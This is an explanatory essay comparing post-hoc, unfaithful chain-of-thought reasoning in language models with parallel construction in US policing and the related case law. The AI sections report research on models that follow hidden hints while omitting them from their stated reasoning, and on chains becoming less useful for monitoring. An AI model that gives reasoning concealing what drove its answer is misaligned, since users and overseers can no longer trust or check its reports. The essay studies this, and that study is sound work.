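# Retrofitted Justification in AI Reasoning: Parallel Construction, Discovery and Justification, and How to Tell When Reasons Came After the Conclusion

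## What it means for reasons to come after the conclusion

Retrofitted justification means settling on a conclusion, finding reasons for it afterwards, and presenting those reasons as what led to it. Lawyers encounter it when officials defend a decision on grounds they thought of later, and philosophers know it from an old dispute over whether the origin of a belief bears on its justification. It has become a practical matter in artificial intelligence because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write out reasons for their answers, and people rely on those reasons to judge the answers and to learn how the models work.

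Suppose a user gives a model a question with four options, A to D, below a note saying that an expert favours B. The model writes a derivation in which each step seems to follow from the last, and answers B. The derivation never mentions the note. When the user deletes the note and asks again, the model answers C. Researchers use almost exactly this set-up. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) opened their prompts with a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a particular option, always one that the model had not picked by itself.

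The note evidently made the difference, but nobody can tell how from the text alone. The note may have settled the answer before the model wrote anything, in which case the derivation played no part in reaching B. Or it may have influenced a doubtful step in the derivation, so that the model did reach B by working through the text.

### How a model gets to an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using all the text so far to compute the next token. The computation behind a single token is limited, and a hard problem needs more. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the model can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result and using it as input for the next step, much as a person writes down their working in a maths problem. This step-by-step text before the final answer is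 the chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write such a chain, often a long one, before answering.

In work on chain-of-thought prompting, "reasoning" means less than it seems to. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that Jason Wei and colleagues, who popularised the method, used the word for producing intermediate text before a solution. They defined a chain of thought as reasoning steps that "lead to the final output". Later researchers came to doubt that the steps do lead to the output.

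*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do a far wider range of tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could, and that its chains are substantially less useful for monitoring. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have raised similar concerns about their own newest models, though Google DeepMind still describes the chains of its Gemini 4 Argon as legible and informative. A model that can settle a question without writing anything could write its reasons afterwards. This ability doesn't show that a model does so, but it could now happen on a wider range of questions.

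To get evidence beyond a model's written reasoning, researchers can read and alter its activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations, such as the answer the model will give. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a simple probe. They gave models questions with two possible answers and recorded the activations at the last token before the chain of thought began. They then averaged the activations separately for the questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no". Subtracting the "no" average from the "yes" average gives a direction in the space of activations. The more closely the activations on a new question line up with that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts a "yes".

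A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To show that, researchers have to intervene, which means deliberately changing the reasoning text or the activations to see what changes downstream. Cox and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model was writing. In separate runs, they replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis or with a version containing a mistake.

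### Order, dependence, disclosure, support

Retrofitted justification consists of reasons or evidence that a person or system assembles after fixing on a conclusion and presents as what led to it. Here, a person or system has fixed on a conclusion if they would give it as their answer when stopped at that moment, even though it may still change. Presenting reasons this way requires no intent to deceive, since a reader will take text that ends in "therefore B" as an account of how B was reached, whatever produced the text.

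Post-hoc reasoning is the broader class of reasoning that a model writes after its answer is determined, whether or not it misleads anyone. Cox and colleagues use the term in much this way and call the early answer "pre-committed". They also explain why such reasoning need not be a fault. Suppose a model can answer an easy question in one step, and a researcher plants a mistake in its chain of thought. The model can follow the written steps to a wrong answer or disregard them and give the right one. Most users would rather have the right answer, even though the written steps no longer explain it.

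The fact that reasons came after the conclusion shows little on its own, so it helps to ask four separate questions about any stated reasons. The first is about order, or whether the reasons came before the conclusion. The second is about dependence, or whether the conclusion would change if the reasons did. The third is about disclosure, or whether the reasons name what actually produced the conclusion. The fourth is about support, or whether the reasons support the conclusion, regardless of who found them and when.

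| Case | Order | Dependence | Disclosure | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematician guesses a theorem, then proves it | No, the guess came first | The guess did not rest on the proof; the claim to have a theorem does | The proof omits the guess, and no reader expects to find it there | Yes |
| A police officer with a secret tip follows a car, waits for a traffic offence and reports only the offence | No, the officer had already chosen the car | The legal power to stop the car does; the choice of car does not | No | Yes, as grounds for a traffic stop |
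| The model answers B below the expert's note | Not visible in the text | Not visible in the text | No, the note is missing | Only if the derivation is valid |
| A model has the answer at once, then checks it step by step | No | Yes, a failed check would change the answer | Yes, if the text describes the steps as a check | Yes, if the steps hold |

The mathematician, the officer and the checking model all had their conclusions before their reasons, but only the officer retrofitted a justification. Unlike a proof, which need not show how its author came to believe the theorem, a police report that gives the grounds for a stop is supposed to state what led the officer to make it, and a court will read it that way. The officer's report is a simple form of parallel construction, in which investigators build a second, presentable route to evidence to conceal the first.

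The model with the note is harder to classify. Its derivation fails to disclose the note whether or not the reasons came after the conclusion. But if the note influenced the model only halfway through, by tipping a doubtful step, then B was not fixed before the reasons, and the model's failing is omitting an influence rather than retrofitting a justification. This is possible, since Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint the chain of thought never mentions can still affect the answer partly through the chain's own text.

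Researchers sometimes conflate whether a model needed its reasoning to reach an answer with whether it reached the answer first. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) say that a model displays post-hoc reasoning when the reasoning was "entirely unnecessary" for arriving at the answer, then restate this as the model arriving at its answer before the chain of thought or early in it. One task in the experiments of Cox and colleagues shows that an answer can be present early and still depend on the chain of thought. Five fairly small models had to say whether a statement about history contained an anachronism, and a probe could predict their answers almost perfectly before the chain began. But when the researchers took cases a model had got right and replaced its chain with one containing a misleading mistake, each model changed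 its answer more than half the time.

### What faithfulness adds

Most of the technical literature discusses these matters under the heading of faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning correctly describes the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as a correct "causal abstraction" of the model's computation, a simplified account that keeps the causes that mattered and correctly describes how they relate. The account doesn't have to list every internal operation. The paper breaks this definition down into four desiderata.

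Causal relevance and causal dependence both concern whether an answer depends on the reasoning given for it. Causal relevance applies to a single step. If replacing the step with its logical negation leaves the answer unchanged, the step had no effect. Causal dependence applies to the conclusion, which must depend on the stated reasoning. For example, a model given a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm correctly works out a third side of 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt also includes a false hint that the three sides sum to 32, the model may copy 32 into its last line without mentioning the hint. The geometry above that line is then no longer the reason for the answer.

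Completeness concerns disclosure and requires the chain to include all the critical causes. Soundness requires the steps to meet the standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or, in a legal setting, the law. That covers much of support, but correct steps from a false premise still leave a conclusion unsupported. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly, but they also count it among four properties that are jointly necessary. The first position is better because an accurate report of a bad argument is still accurate. Support is therefore best judged separately from faithfulness.

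None of the four desiderata concerns whether the reasons or the conclusion came first. By this standard, a chain of thought can be faithful even if a probe could have read the answer before the steps were written, provided that the answer still depended on those steps and the chain leaves out no major cause.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) use information theory to draw a related division. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. The chain is sufficient if H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the chain, is low. It is complete if I(P; A | C), the information the prompt adds about the answer once the chain is known, is close to zero. It is necessary if changing C changes A. They call the three properties logically independent, which is mostly right. A chain can predict the answer without causing it,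 or cause the answer while omitting something in the prompt that also mattered.

This independence breaks down when the chain fully determines the answer, as it does in the running example. The prompt cannot remove more uncertainty than the chain leaves, so I(P; A | C) cannot exceed H(A | C), and a chain that fully determines the answer is automatically complete in this sense. Anyone who reads the tidy derivation of B can predict B without the note, yet the derivation still conceals the note. In Jia and colleagues' own example of a completeness failure, the hint changes the answer but barely changes the chain, so the chain no longer predicts the answer well. If the derivation changed to fit the hint, the same definition would not detect a failure. The completeness that Barez and colleagues ask for requires disclosure, which informational completeness does not.

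Researchers disagree about how much omissions should count against a chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any chain of thought is a compressed report of a computation spread across many parts of the model, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Barez and colleagues treat completeness as part of faithfulness, so they consider a chain of thought that omits a critical cause unfaithful by definition. The disagreement is partly about what "faithful" means. On either view, the derivation of B does not disclose the note, and whether the answer depended on the derivation still has to be tested by experiment.

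### How much research relies on it

The definitions matter partly because people build on the assumption that chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues tried to measure how many do. They collected the 1,000 most recent arXiv papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and ran to at least eight pages. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the papers into five levels based on excerpts, chiefly the abstract, the opening, the conclusion and the sentences around words such as "interpretability". Papers at the first level make no claim about interpretability, those at the second mention it only rhetorically, and those at the third show the chain to people as an explanation. At the last two levels, the paper's method or its safety argument depends on the chain. The main test in GPT-4o's instructions was which of a paper's claims would become false if someone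 proved that chains of thought do not reflect the model's computation.

By this count, 21.7% of the papers rested a central claim on the chain being faithful, 18.6% in their methods and 3.1% in arguments about safety or deployment. The figure is probably too high. In one check, a human reader rated 100 randomly chosen papers blind and agreed with GPT-4o to within one level on 80% of them. But GPT-4o put ten papers in the top two levels that the human reader placed lower. If the sample resembled the whole, GPT-4o would have put about 22 of the 100 in those levels, and the human reader would have rejected nearly half of them. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought inside a method, for instance as a training signal, without explicitly discussing interpretability. Counting only explicit claims might bring the figure nearer 12%, unless GPT-4o also missed papers that belonged in the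 count.

The shares were higher in two fields where mistakes can do serious harm: 14 of 35 medical papers (40%) and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous systems (38%). Law and finance had 3 of 13, too few to conclude much. All three groups are small, although the researchers added further automated and manual checks for each. They illustrate the harm with a self-driving car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while the chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trust the chain of thought then look for a fault in detection when the fault was in classification.

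## Parallel construction: giving evidence a second origin

In parallel construction, investigators who already have a piece of information find it again by a route they are willing to describe in court. Babazadeh (2018), in *Concealing Evidence*, gives an example. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, reads a man's emails and learns that he has received a package of drugs and plans to keep them in his kitchen cabinet. The agency tells the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which sends officers to patrol his neighborhood. The officers see people coming and going with suspicious-looking packages, use this to get a search warrant, and find the drugs in the kitchen cabinet.

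Everything the officers tell the judge may be true, but they leave out why they were watching that house. They did see the packages, which may have been sufficient grounds for a warrant. The warrant legally depends on the packages, but nobody would have been there to see them without the emails. Babazadeh describes the DEA as "working backwards from the conclusion".

Agencies have understandable motives for this. Intelligence officers looking for foreign threats also find evidence of ordinary crime, and they want the police to act on it without revealing a surveillance programme in open court. Babazadeh adds motives that are harder to defend. Keeping a method secret prevents defendants from challenging it and judges from ruling on it, so no court can restrict its use.

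Sometimes the second route is little more than a formality. Under a programme called Hemisphere, DEA agents could search a large archive of AT&T call records. They were instructed to subpoena the records they had already found, so that a court would see the subpoena and never hear of Hemisphere. The subpoena produced the same records and changed only the account of where they came from. The FBI set similar terms when it let police in Oklahoma City use StingRays, devices that locate phones by imitating a phone tower. Police could treat the results as leads, but had to confirm the location by "additional and independent investigative means" that a court would accept.

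### How the practice became known

The practice made national news on August 5, 2013, when Reuters reporters Shiffman and Cooke described the work of the DEA's Special Operations Division. The division passes tips from intercepts, informants, wiretaps and phone records to agents and police around the country. In a document the reporters reviewed, the DEA ordered agents to leave the division out of investigative reports, affidavits, testimony and even discussions with prosecutors, and to "recreate the information" by normal techniques. A former agent said he and his colleagues would hear only that a certain vehicle would be at a certain truck stop at a certain time. They would ask the state police to find an excuse to stop it and have a dog search it for drugs, then pretend the investigation had begun with the stop.

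A dozen current or former federal agents told Reuters that they had used parallel construction, and most defended it. But it troubled a Florida prosecutor, whom a DEA agent had told that a case began with a tip from an informant. When the prosecutor pressed for details, a supervisor admitted that the tip came from an NSA intercept. The prosecutor lost confidence in the investigation and never filed charges.

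Defence lawyers who handled big cocaine cases in the 1990s already knew most of this story, according to emptywheel's *About the Reuters DEA Special Operations Division Story* (2013). The DEA described the division in its published history, but the origins of particular cases were secret.

A longer investigation, Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side*, followed in January 2018. It draws on records from 95 criminal cases and 24 interviews with defence lawyers, current and former officials and other experts. Human Rights Watch uses the term "parallel construction" for cases where US government bodies deliberately hide where their evidence came from behind "an alternative explanation for how the authorities discovered it". Its researchers found the idea in a 1983 government document, which proposed that drug agencies develop their evidence independently to build a "firebreak" between the courtroom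 and the intelligence source.

Traffic stops are among the best-documented techniques. In a "whisper stop", federal agents tell local police that a car contains drugs and ask them to find their own reason to pull it over. Police also call this a "wall stop", because it puts a wall between the larger investigation and the suspect. Some defendants have learned of such stops only by luck. In New Mexico, an officer mentioned a "whisper stop from DEA" to a dispatcher without realising he was being recorded. A man convicted in Arizona learned that the DEA had requested his stop only when the records later emerged in a California court.

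Nobody knows how common the practice is. Robert Litt, a former general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, told Human Rights Watch that it occurs in a small minority of criminal cases. A senior DEA official told Reuters that agents use it every day. Both could be right, because the United States prosecutes so many cases. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the subject is unusually hard to research, because the practice is meant to stay hidden from everyone outside government. It found dozens of published court opinions that mention wall or whisper stops, involving many states and agencies. But these opinions come from cases in which the government admitted the practice or failed to conceal it, so they cannot show how often it succeeds.

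### The case for it and the case against

Defenders of parallel construction argue that a judge doesn't need to know about the first source, though few defend lying to the judge. In a 2013 hearing in California, the federal prosecutor Waqar Hasib said it would be a problem if an affidavit named a false source. He was not concerned about the government using one investigative technique and then another "to re-create what they found the first time". He considered the second technique an independent source, meaning a lawful way of getting the evidence that doesn't depend on an earlier unlawful one.

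Secrecy also protects people and methods. When cross-examined about a whisper stop, a Georgia state trooper agreed that he had been pretending, but insisted that he had a valid reason to stop the driver and had kept quiet about the rest to protect an informant. DEA trainers taught agents that they must both prove their cases openly to a jury and protect the sources that made the cases possible. Their training slides cited *Scher v. United States*, a 1938 case in which an agent followed up a tip and caught a man handling untaxed whiskey. The Supreme Court held that the defendant had no right to learn the source of the tip, because the legality of the officers' actions depended on what they themselves saw and heard. Babazadeh finds this ruling a weak basis for parallel construction.

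If police find heroin in a van, the heroin is real no matter why they were following the van. Nathaniel Burney, a former New York narcotics prosecutor, wrote that once a driver commits a traffic offence and a dog smells drugs, the original reason for following him is "not only unnecessary but irrelevant". Courts have largely agreed about the stop. Under *Whren v. United States*, police may stop a driver for a real traffic offence whatever their other motives.

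*NSA and DEA Intelligence Sharing* (Reid, 2015) makes a more careful defence, comparing intelligence tips with the anonymous tips and informants that commonly start investigations and arguing that existing procedures protect defendants well enough. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a judge can examine secret evidence in private and decide whether the defence should get a redacted version. This would answer much of the criticism if the judge always knew the evidence existed. But the DEA told its agents not to mention the Special Operations Division to prosecutors, and a prosecutor who has never heard of an intercept cannot show it to a judge. Babazadeh reads the DEA's training materials as aiming to minimise the classified evidence that the trial prosecutor comes across.

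Whether a second route really was independent of the first is a legal question, and the defence is entitled to argue about it before a judge. The critics' main objection, argued by Human Rights Watch, is that when agents conceal the first route, the government decides the question in place of the judge and in its own favour. Elizabeth Laporte, the judge who heard Hasib's argument, saw little harm in the government citing one informant to protect another. But she was troubled by the idea of a legal search that agents would never have made without what they learned from an earlier illegal one.

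Concealing the first source can do harm even when that source was legal. Shiffman said in Democracy Now!'s *A Domestic Surveillance Scandal at the DEA?* that the original collection seemed legitimate. The lawyers he interviewed worried less about the grounds for the stops than about evidence defendants would never know to request. A defendant who doesn't know there was an informant can't show that the informant had a grudge or talked him into the crime.

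The argument from real evidence is also weaker than it looks. One agent told Reuters that the division's tips were about 60% accurate. Finding drugs in a cabinet proves that one tip was right, but a search that finds nothing seldom leads to a trial. A judge who sees only the successes cannot tell how reliable the source is or how many innocent people the police stopped because of it.

### When an algorithm supplies the tip

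Face-recognition software compares a picture from a crime scene with a database of photographs and returns the faces it scores as most similar. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) draws on records from police in 15 states who had used such software in more than 1,000 investigations. Officers often hid this in their public reports by writing that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means" or by crediting a witness or another officer. The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, attached the message "Please do not document this investigative lead" to every search result.

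Miami police ran 2,500 searches over four years in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests. The Washington Post found that only 1 in 16 of the people arrested had learned about the software. That figure may exaggerate the concealment a little, because officers sometimes used the software for other purposes, such as finding the social media accounts of people they already suspected. But most of the 100 or so departments the reporters approached did not supply arrest records, and those departments are probably no more open than the ones that did.

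Some departments replied that they never arrest anyone on a computer match alone and so have no duty to disclose it. The arrest of Quran Reid shows how that reasoning can fail. A Louisiana detective swore in an affidavit that "a credible source" had advised him to look at Reid, but the source was face-recognition software. Reid lived in Atlanta and said he had never been to Louisiana. He spent six days in jail, and the case collapsed after his lawyer pointed out that Reid, unlike the man in the picture, has a mole on his face.

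Police can test a tip about drugs in a cabinet fairly well by opening the cabinet, but their test of a face match is often weaker. If they show a witness the photograph that the software picked, the software has already selected that person for resembling the culprit, so a "yes" adds less than it would if the witness had named the same person unprompted.

Resch, in *Digital Parallel Construction*, tells defence lawyers how to spot a hidden step of this kind. In one of his scenarios, a camera films a getaway car at night and the number plate is an unreadable smear. An investigator runs the film through "AI enhancement" software, which can invent detail, and gets "ABC-123". Police trace the owner and build an ordinary case, and an officer writes that he "observed" the plate. Resch advises lawyers to look for the moment when the police knew something that their materials could not have told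 them:

- The report describes a face or a plate in detail that nobody can see in the original footage.
- Police recover a video on Monday and name a suspect on Tuesday, with no interviews in between.
- File names or properties contain words such as "enhanced" or "upscale".
- A confidential tip arrives that fits exactly what an algorithm could have produced.

None of these signs is proof, since an officer may really recognise a blurred figure from earlier arrests, but a lawyer can use them to decide what to ask about. Resch recommends asking which tools handled the footage, in what order and with what settings, because police can easily give a misleading answer to "Did you use AI?" But the records may no longer exist. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept police reports written with AI help. One of their reasons was that Draft One, a program that drafts reports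 from body-camera audio, kept no copy of its drafts, so nobody could later prove which words came from the officer.

In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the defendant's side of the problem in *State v. Tybear Miles*, a case about a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Justice Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched footage from two blocks away, recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy" and gave police the man's Instagram username. An officer put the profile picture through face-recognition software and reported a "positive match" for Miles. But one search had ranked Miles eighth out of ten candidates, while another had put five pictures of him in the first five places. The informant later identified Miles from a mugshot.

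Much like the defenders of parallel construction, the State argued that the software was merely an "investigatory tool" that it would not use at trial, and that the informant's information alone would have led police to Miles. The court still ordered prosecutors to identify the software and explain how police used it, because this could help Miles challenge the identifications, criticise the investigation or point to another man on the list. It declined to treat the thirteen items that an earlier defendant had won as a checklist for every case. It also reversed an order to hand over the software's source code, though Miles can ask again if he shows a particular need for it.

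EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, presents the ruling in *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) as a duty to disclose any use of the technology. The court ruled more cautiously, on the facts of this case, but added that such basic information will usually be the minimum for a fair trial. The officer in Miles's case had also mentioned the search in his report, an advantage many defendants lack. The ruling is less help to someone whose police report contains only the words "investigative means". EPIC notes that the rest of the country has no set standard on whether police must disclose face recognition, so defendants usually rely on the police to volunteer it. Even in New Jersey, legislators were still trying to find out how police use the technology before deciding on limits, Janoski reported in November in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards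 for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (2026).

### How far the comparison with a model holds

The model that answers B after seeing an expert's note, and never mentions the note, resembles the officers in Babazadeh's example. In both cases, a source hidden from the audience pointed to the answer, and the audience is shown a presentable way of reaching it. Some of Resch's signs also apply to models. A model that copies the hinted 32 into its geometry answer writes a number that its own working could not have produced, much like an officer who claims to have read a plate that nobody could read. But a derivation in which every step looks plausible gives a reader no more evidence of a hidden source than a well-chosen traffic stop does.

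The comparison is most likely to fail on intent. Human Rights Watch's definition requires a deliberate effort to conceal, and a model might omit the note without anything that amounts to a decision to hide it. Some people involved in parallel construction don't intend to conceal anything either. A trooper told only to look out for a white car can testify honestly about its broken tail light without knowing what he is helping to conceal. But someone further up the chain does know, and in the model's case there may be no one who does.

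Parallel construction also usually involves separate people, with some holding the tip and others building the second route. Lawyers can question them separately and compare their records, which is how the Florida prosecutor learned the truth. In a model, the same network processes the note and writes the derivation. If the note only influenced a step along the way, there is no complete first route to uncover.

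The last difference is that a model breaks no rule by taking an expert's opinion into account, and often should do so. US courts normally exclude evidence that the government obtained illegally, and much of the anger about parallel construction comes from its use to get around that rule. But the lawyers who spoke to Shiffman objected mainly to the loss of disclosure, and that objection applies to the model too. A user who doesn't know about the note cannot ask whether the expert was right or even existed.

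Unlike courts, researchers can delete the note and ask the model the same question again, as many times as they like. In the Miles case, the State claimed that police would have reached Miles without the software. Miles denied this, but neither side could test it.

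## When a second route to evidence counts as independent

The State's argument in the Miles case, that police would have found him without the software, is an old one in American courts. The leading decision on it is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. United States* (1988), in which the first route to the evidence was an illegal search. The exclusionary rule bars prosecutors from using things that police seized in an unlawful search, or testimony about what officers saw there. It also covers evidence that police found only because of the unlawful search, which lawyers call the "fruit of the poisonous tree". If officers illegally read a letter that mentions a storage locker and then find a gun in the locker, a court will normally exclude both. Courts exclude reliable evidence to remove the incentive to search illegally. But as *Murray* explains, they also try not to make the police worse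 off than lawful conduct would have left them, and the exceptions to the rule follow largely from that aim.

The independent source exception dates from *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920). Federal agents had illegally taken a company's papers and copied them. After a judge made them return the papers, the government used what it had learned to subpoena the originals. The Supreme Court would not allow this, but Justice Holmes added that facts learned illegally do not become "sacred and inaccessible". If the government also learns them from an independent source, it can prove them like any others. The DEA agents who subpoenaed call records they had already found through Hemisphere did much the same as the government in *Silverthorne*, but the ruling would forbid this only if the Hemisphere search was illegal.

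Inevitable discovery applies when the police never completed a lawful route to the evidence but would have. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), officers violated a suspect's right to a lawyer, and his statements led them to his victim's body. A search was already under way, and police called it off only because they now knew where to look. The Court admitted the evidence about the body because the searchers would have found the body anyway.

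The attenuation exception allows evidence that an illegal act helped to produce if the connection between them has become too weak to matter. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), agents arrested a man without sufficient grounds. Several days after his release, he came back and made a statement. He would probably never have made it without the arrest, but the Court let prosecutors use it because he had returned voluntarily.

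### The warehouse in South Boston

On April 6, 1983, federal agents were watching Michael Murray and several others because of tips from informants. They saw Murray and James Carter drive a truck and a camper into a warehouse in South Boston. When the two men drove out about 20 minutes later, the agents glimpsed a tractor-trailer inside with a long, dark container. Officers later lawfully stopped both vehicles and found marijuana in each.

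A DEA supervisor then forced the warehouse door with a tire iron. Nobody was inside, but the agents saw many bales wrapped in burlap. They left the bales there and watched the building while one of the agents who had been inside prepared a warrant application. The application did not mention the entry or anything the agents had seen during it. A magistrate issued the warrant at 10:40 that night, about eight hours after the entry. The agents went back in and seized 270 bales of marijuana and notebooks listing customers.

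Murray and Carter argued that the independent source exception should cover only evidence that police find for the first time in a lawful search. The Court rejected this by four votes to three, with two justices taking no part. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the agents had learned about the marijuana twice, once illegally and once with a warrant. The decision depended on whether the illegal search had contributed to the lawful one, not on which came first.

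Scalia named two ways the entry might have affected the warrant. The agents might have decided to seek it because of what they saw in the warehouse, or they might have told the magistrate what they saw and so influenced the decision to issue it. If either happened, the warrant was not an independent source. The trial judge had found that the warrant application did not mention the entry or anything the agents saw, which largely settled the question about the magistrate. But the judge had never explicitly found that the agents would have sought a warrant if they had not entered the warehouse.

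The appeals court had said it was "absolutely certain" that the entry contributed nothing. Scalia replied that finding facts was the trial court's job. The trial judge had found that the agents went in partly to stop anyone destroying evidence. This gave the government some support, because agents who wanted to preserve evidence may already have planned to return for it with a warrant. Scalia thought this too uncertain to rely on. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to determine what the agents would have done without the entry.

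Whether the agents would have sought a warrant anyway is a slightly different question from whether the entry prompted them to seek it, although Scalia moved between the two. Suppose agents plan to apply for a warrant in the morning, but see the bales and rush to the magistrate that night. The bales prompted that application, but the agents would have applied without seeing them. Asking what would have happened anyway fits the aim of leaving the police no worse off, but it is a less reliable guide to how the agents actually reached their decision.

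### Marshall's objection

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought the majority had given officers a reason to search first and apply for a warrant later. Getting a warrant takes time, and a search may find nothing even when there is probable cause (reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime). An officer who breaks in first learns whether applying is worth the time. If he finds drugs, he can leave, write an application that doesn't mention the break-in, and return with a warrant.

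Scalia saw the incentives differently. He argued that an officer who already has probable cause would be foolish to break in, because he would later have to convince a trial court that the break-in affected neither his decision to seek a warrant nor the magistrate's decision to issue one. An officer without probable cause could not use what he found to establish it.

Marshall answered that the officers control nearly all the evidence on these points. They can easily keep the illegal search out of the application, and if they testify that they always meant to get a warrant, a defendant can do little more than say he doesn't believe them. The agents in *Murray* had not started an application before they went in and, according to the FBI agent who supervised his bureau's part in the case, had not even discussed one. Marshall also asked whose intention a court should examine when the agents on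 the scene and their supervisors had different plans.

Marshall wanted courts to rely on "demonstrated historical facts capable of ready verification or impeachment", a phrase from *Nix*. A half-written application that predates the break-in would be such a fact. A discovery of the drugs by a separate team that knew nothing about the break-in would be even better, and he called this the clearest case of an independent source. The majority declined to require such proof, but said judges need not accept officers' assurances and that the exception would not apply where the facts made those assurances implausible.

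Marshall's argument is stronger. An officer's claim that he was going to apply for a warrant is seldom implausible, particularly if he had good grounds for one, so the majority's safeguard will miss many cases in which the break-in prompted the application. But under Marshall's proposal, some officers who really did intend to get a warrant would be unable to prove it. Neither approach helps if the trial court never learns of the first search, as happens when parallel construction succeeds.

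### When the real motive doesn't matter

Eight years later, in *Whren v. United States* (1996), Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that the officers' motives made no difference to whether a traffic stop was lawful. Plainclothes vice officers in Washington, D.C. saw a truck wait unusually long at a stop sign, turn without signalling and speed away. They stopped it and saw bags of crack cocaine in a passenger's hands. The defendants argued that the traffic offences were a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one, because drug officers don't normally care about turn signals. The Court held that the stop was lawful because the driver had broken the traffic rules. A driver who believes that police chose him because of his race can still bring a claim, but under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection rather than the rule against unreasonable searches.

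The agents' reasons mattered in *Murray* because the agents had already acted illegally, and a court had to determine how far the effects of that illegality reached. Nothing illegal came before the stop in *Whren*. The same distinction applies to a whisper stop. A real traffic offence is enough to justify the stop if the federal tip was lawful, but if the tip came from an illegal search, the defendant can argue that the drugs are the fruit of that search.

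### Striking what is false and adding what is missing

*Franks v. Delaware* (1978) deals with falsehoods in the affidavit, the sworn statement in which an officer gives the grounds for a warrant. Judge Deena Calabrese of an Ohio appeals court explains the method in *State v. Tolbert*, a murder case (Calabrese, 2025). The defendant has to show that the officer made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, so an honest mistake is not enough. The court then sets the false statement aside and checks whether the rest of the affidavit still establishes probable cause. If it does, the warrant stands. If not, the warrant is void and the court excludes whatever police found with it.

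Later courts applied the method to omissions. An omission counts as a false statement if the officer intended to mislead the judge or was reckless about misleading the judge. It is material only if the missing fact would have defeated probable cause, so a court has to add the fact and reread the affidavit. By this standard, the agents' silence in *Murray* was immaterial because the bales would have strengthened their application, though mentioning them would also have meant admitting the break-in.

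Ohio has a further rule for inferences that an officer presents as facts. In *State v. Castagnola* (2015), police had a recording of a suspect saying that he had looked up a victim's address in court records. A detective inferred that he had done this online, using his computer, and obtained a warrant to search the computer without telling the judge that this was an inference. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of what police found. An officer may draw reasonable inferences, but the more an inference matters to probable cause, and the longer the chain of reasoning behind it, the more the judge needs to be able to test it. If the officer negligently failed to disclose the inference, the court replaces it with the underlying facts and reassesses the affidavit. If the officer concealed it intentionally or with "conscious indifference", the warrant fails without reassessment.

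### The match in *State v. Tolbert*

The case before Calabrese began on February 14, 2024, when street cameras in Cleveland recorded a man shooting Blake Story. The footage showed the gunman near an apartment building at 403 East 152nd Street before and after the shooting. Six days later, detectives watching live cameras saw a man with similar clothes, hair, build and gait walk from the area of the building to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a fusion center, where police agencies pool intelligence, and the center ran them through the face-recognition software Clearview AI.

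According to the ACLU of Ohio's running record of the case, *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), the search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert. The fusion center told police that Tolbert was a "likely match", but warned in its report that investigators should treat such results as leads and verify them independently. Detective Michael Legg wrote in paragraph 20 of his affidavit that police had "received an identification" through the fusion center, and that the man was on parole at Apartment 1 of the building. He did not mention the software, the other faces or the warning. Police searched the apartment and found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit.

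In January 2025 the trial judge excluded all of it, comparing the fusion center to an anonymous informant. The Record's *Prosecutors say they can’t obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence* reports that prosecutors said they probably could not convict Tolbert without this evidence. That September, Calabrese and two colleagues reversed the ruling because the trial judge had not decided whether Legg's statements were deliberately or recklessly false, or whether the rest of the affidavit was enough. They did not find that the warrant was valid. On January 6, 2026, the trial judge made both findings in Tolbert's favour and excluded the evidence again. The State appealed three days later, and the appeal was still pending in late April, when the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a brief supporting Tolbert.

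Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* describes the State as relying on the independent source doctrine. That label doesn't fit the State's argument very well, because police searched the apartment once, with one warrant, and the application for it included the match. The State argues that other detective work justified the warrant regardless of the match. Under *Franks*, a judge tests that argument by striking paragraph 20 and asking whether the rest of the application still justifies the warrant.

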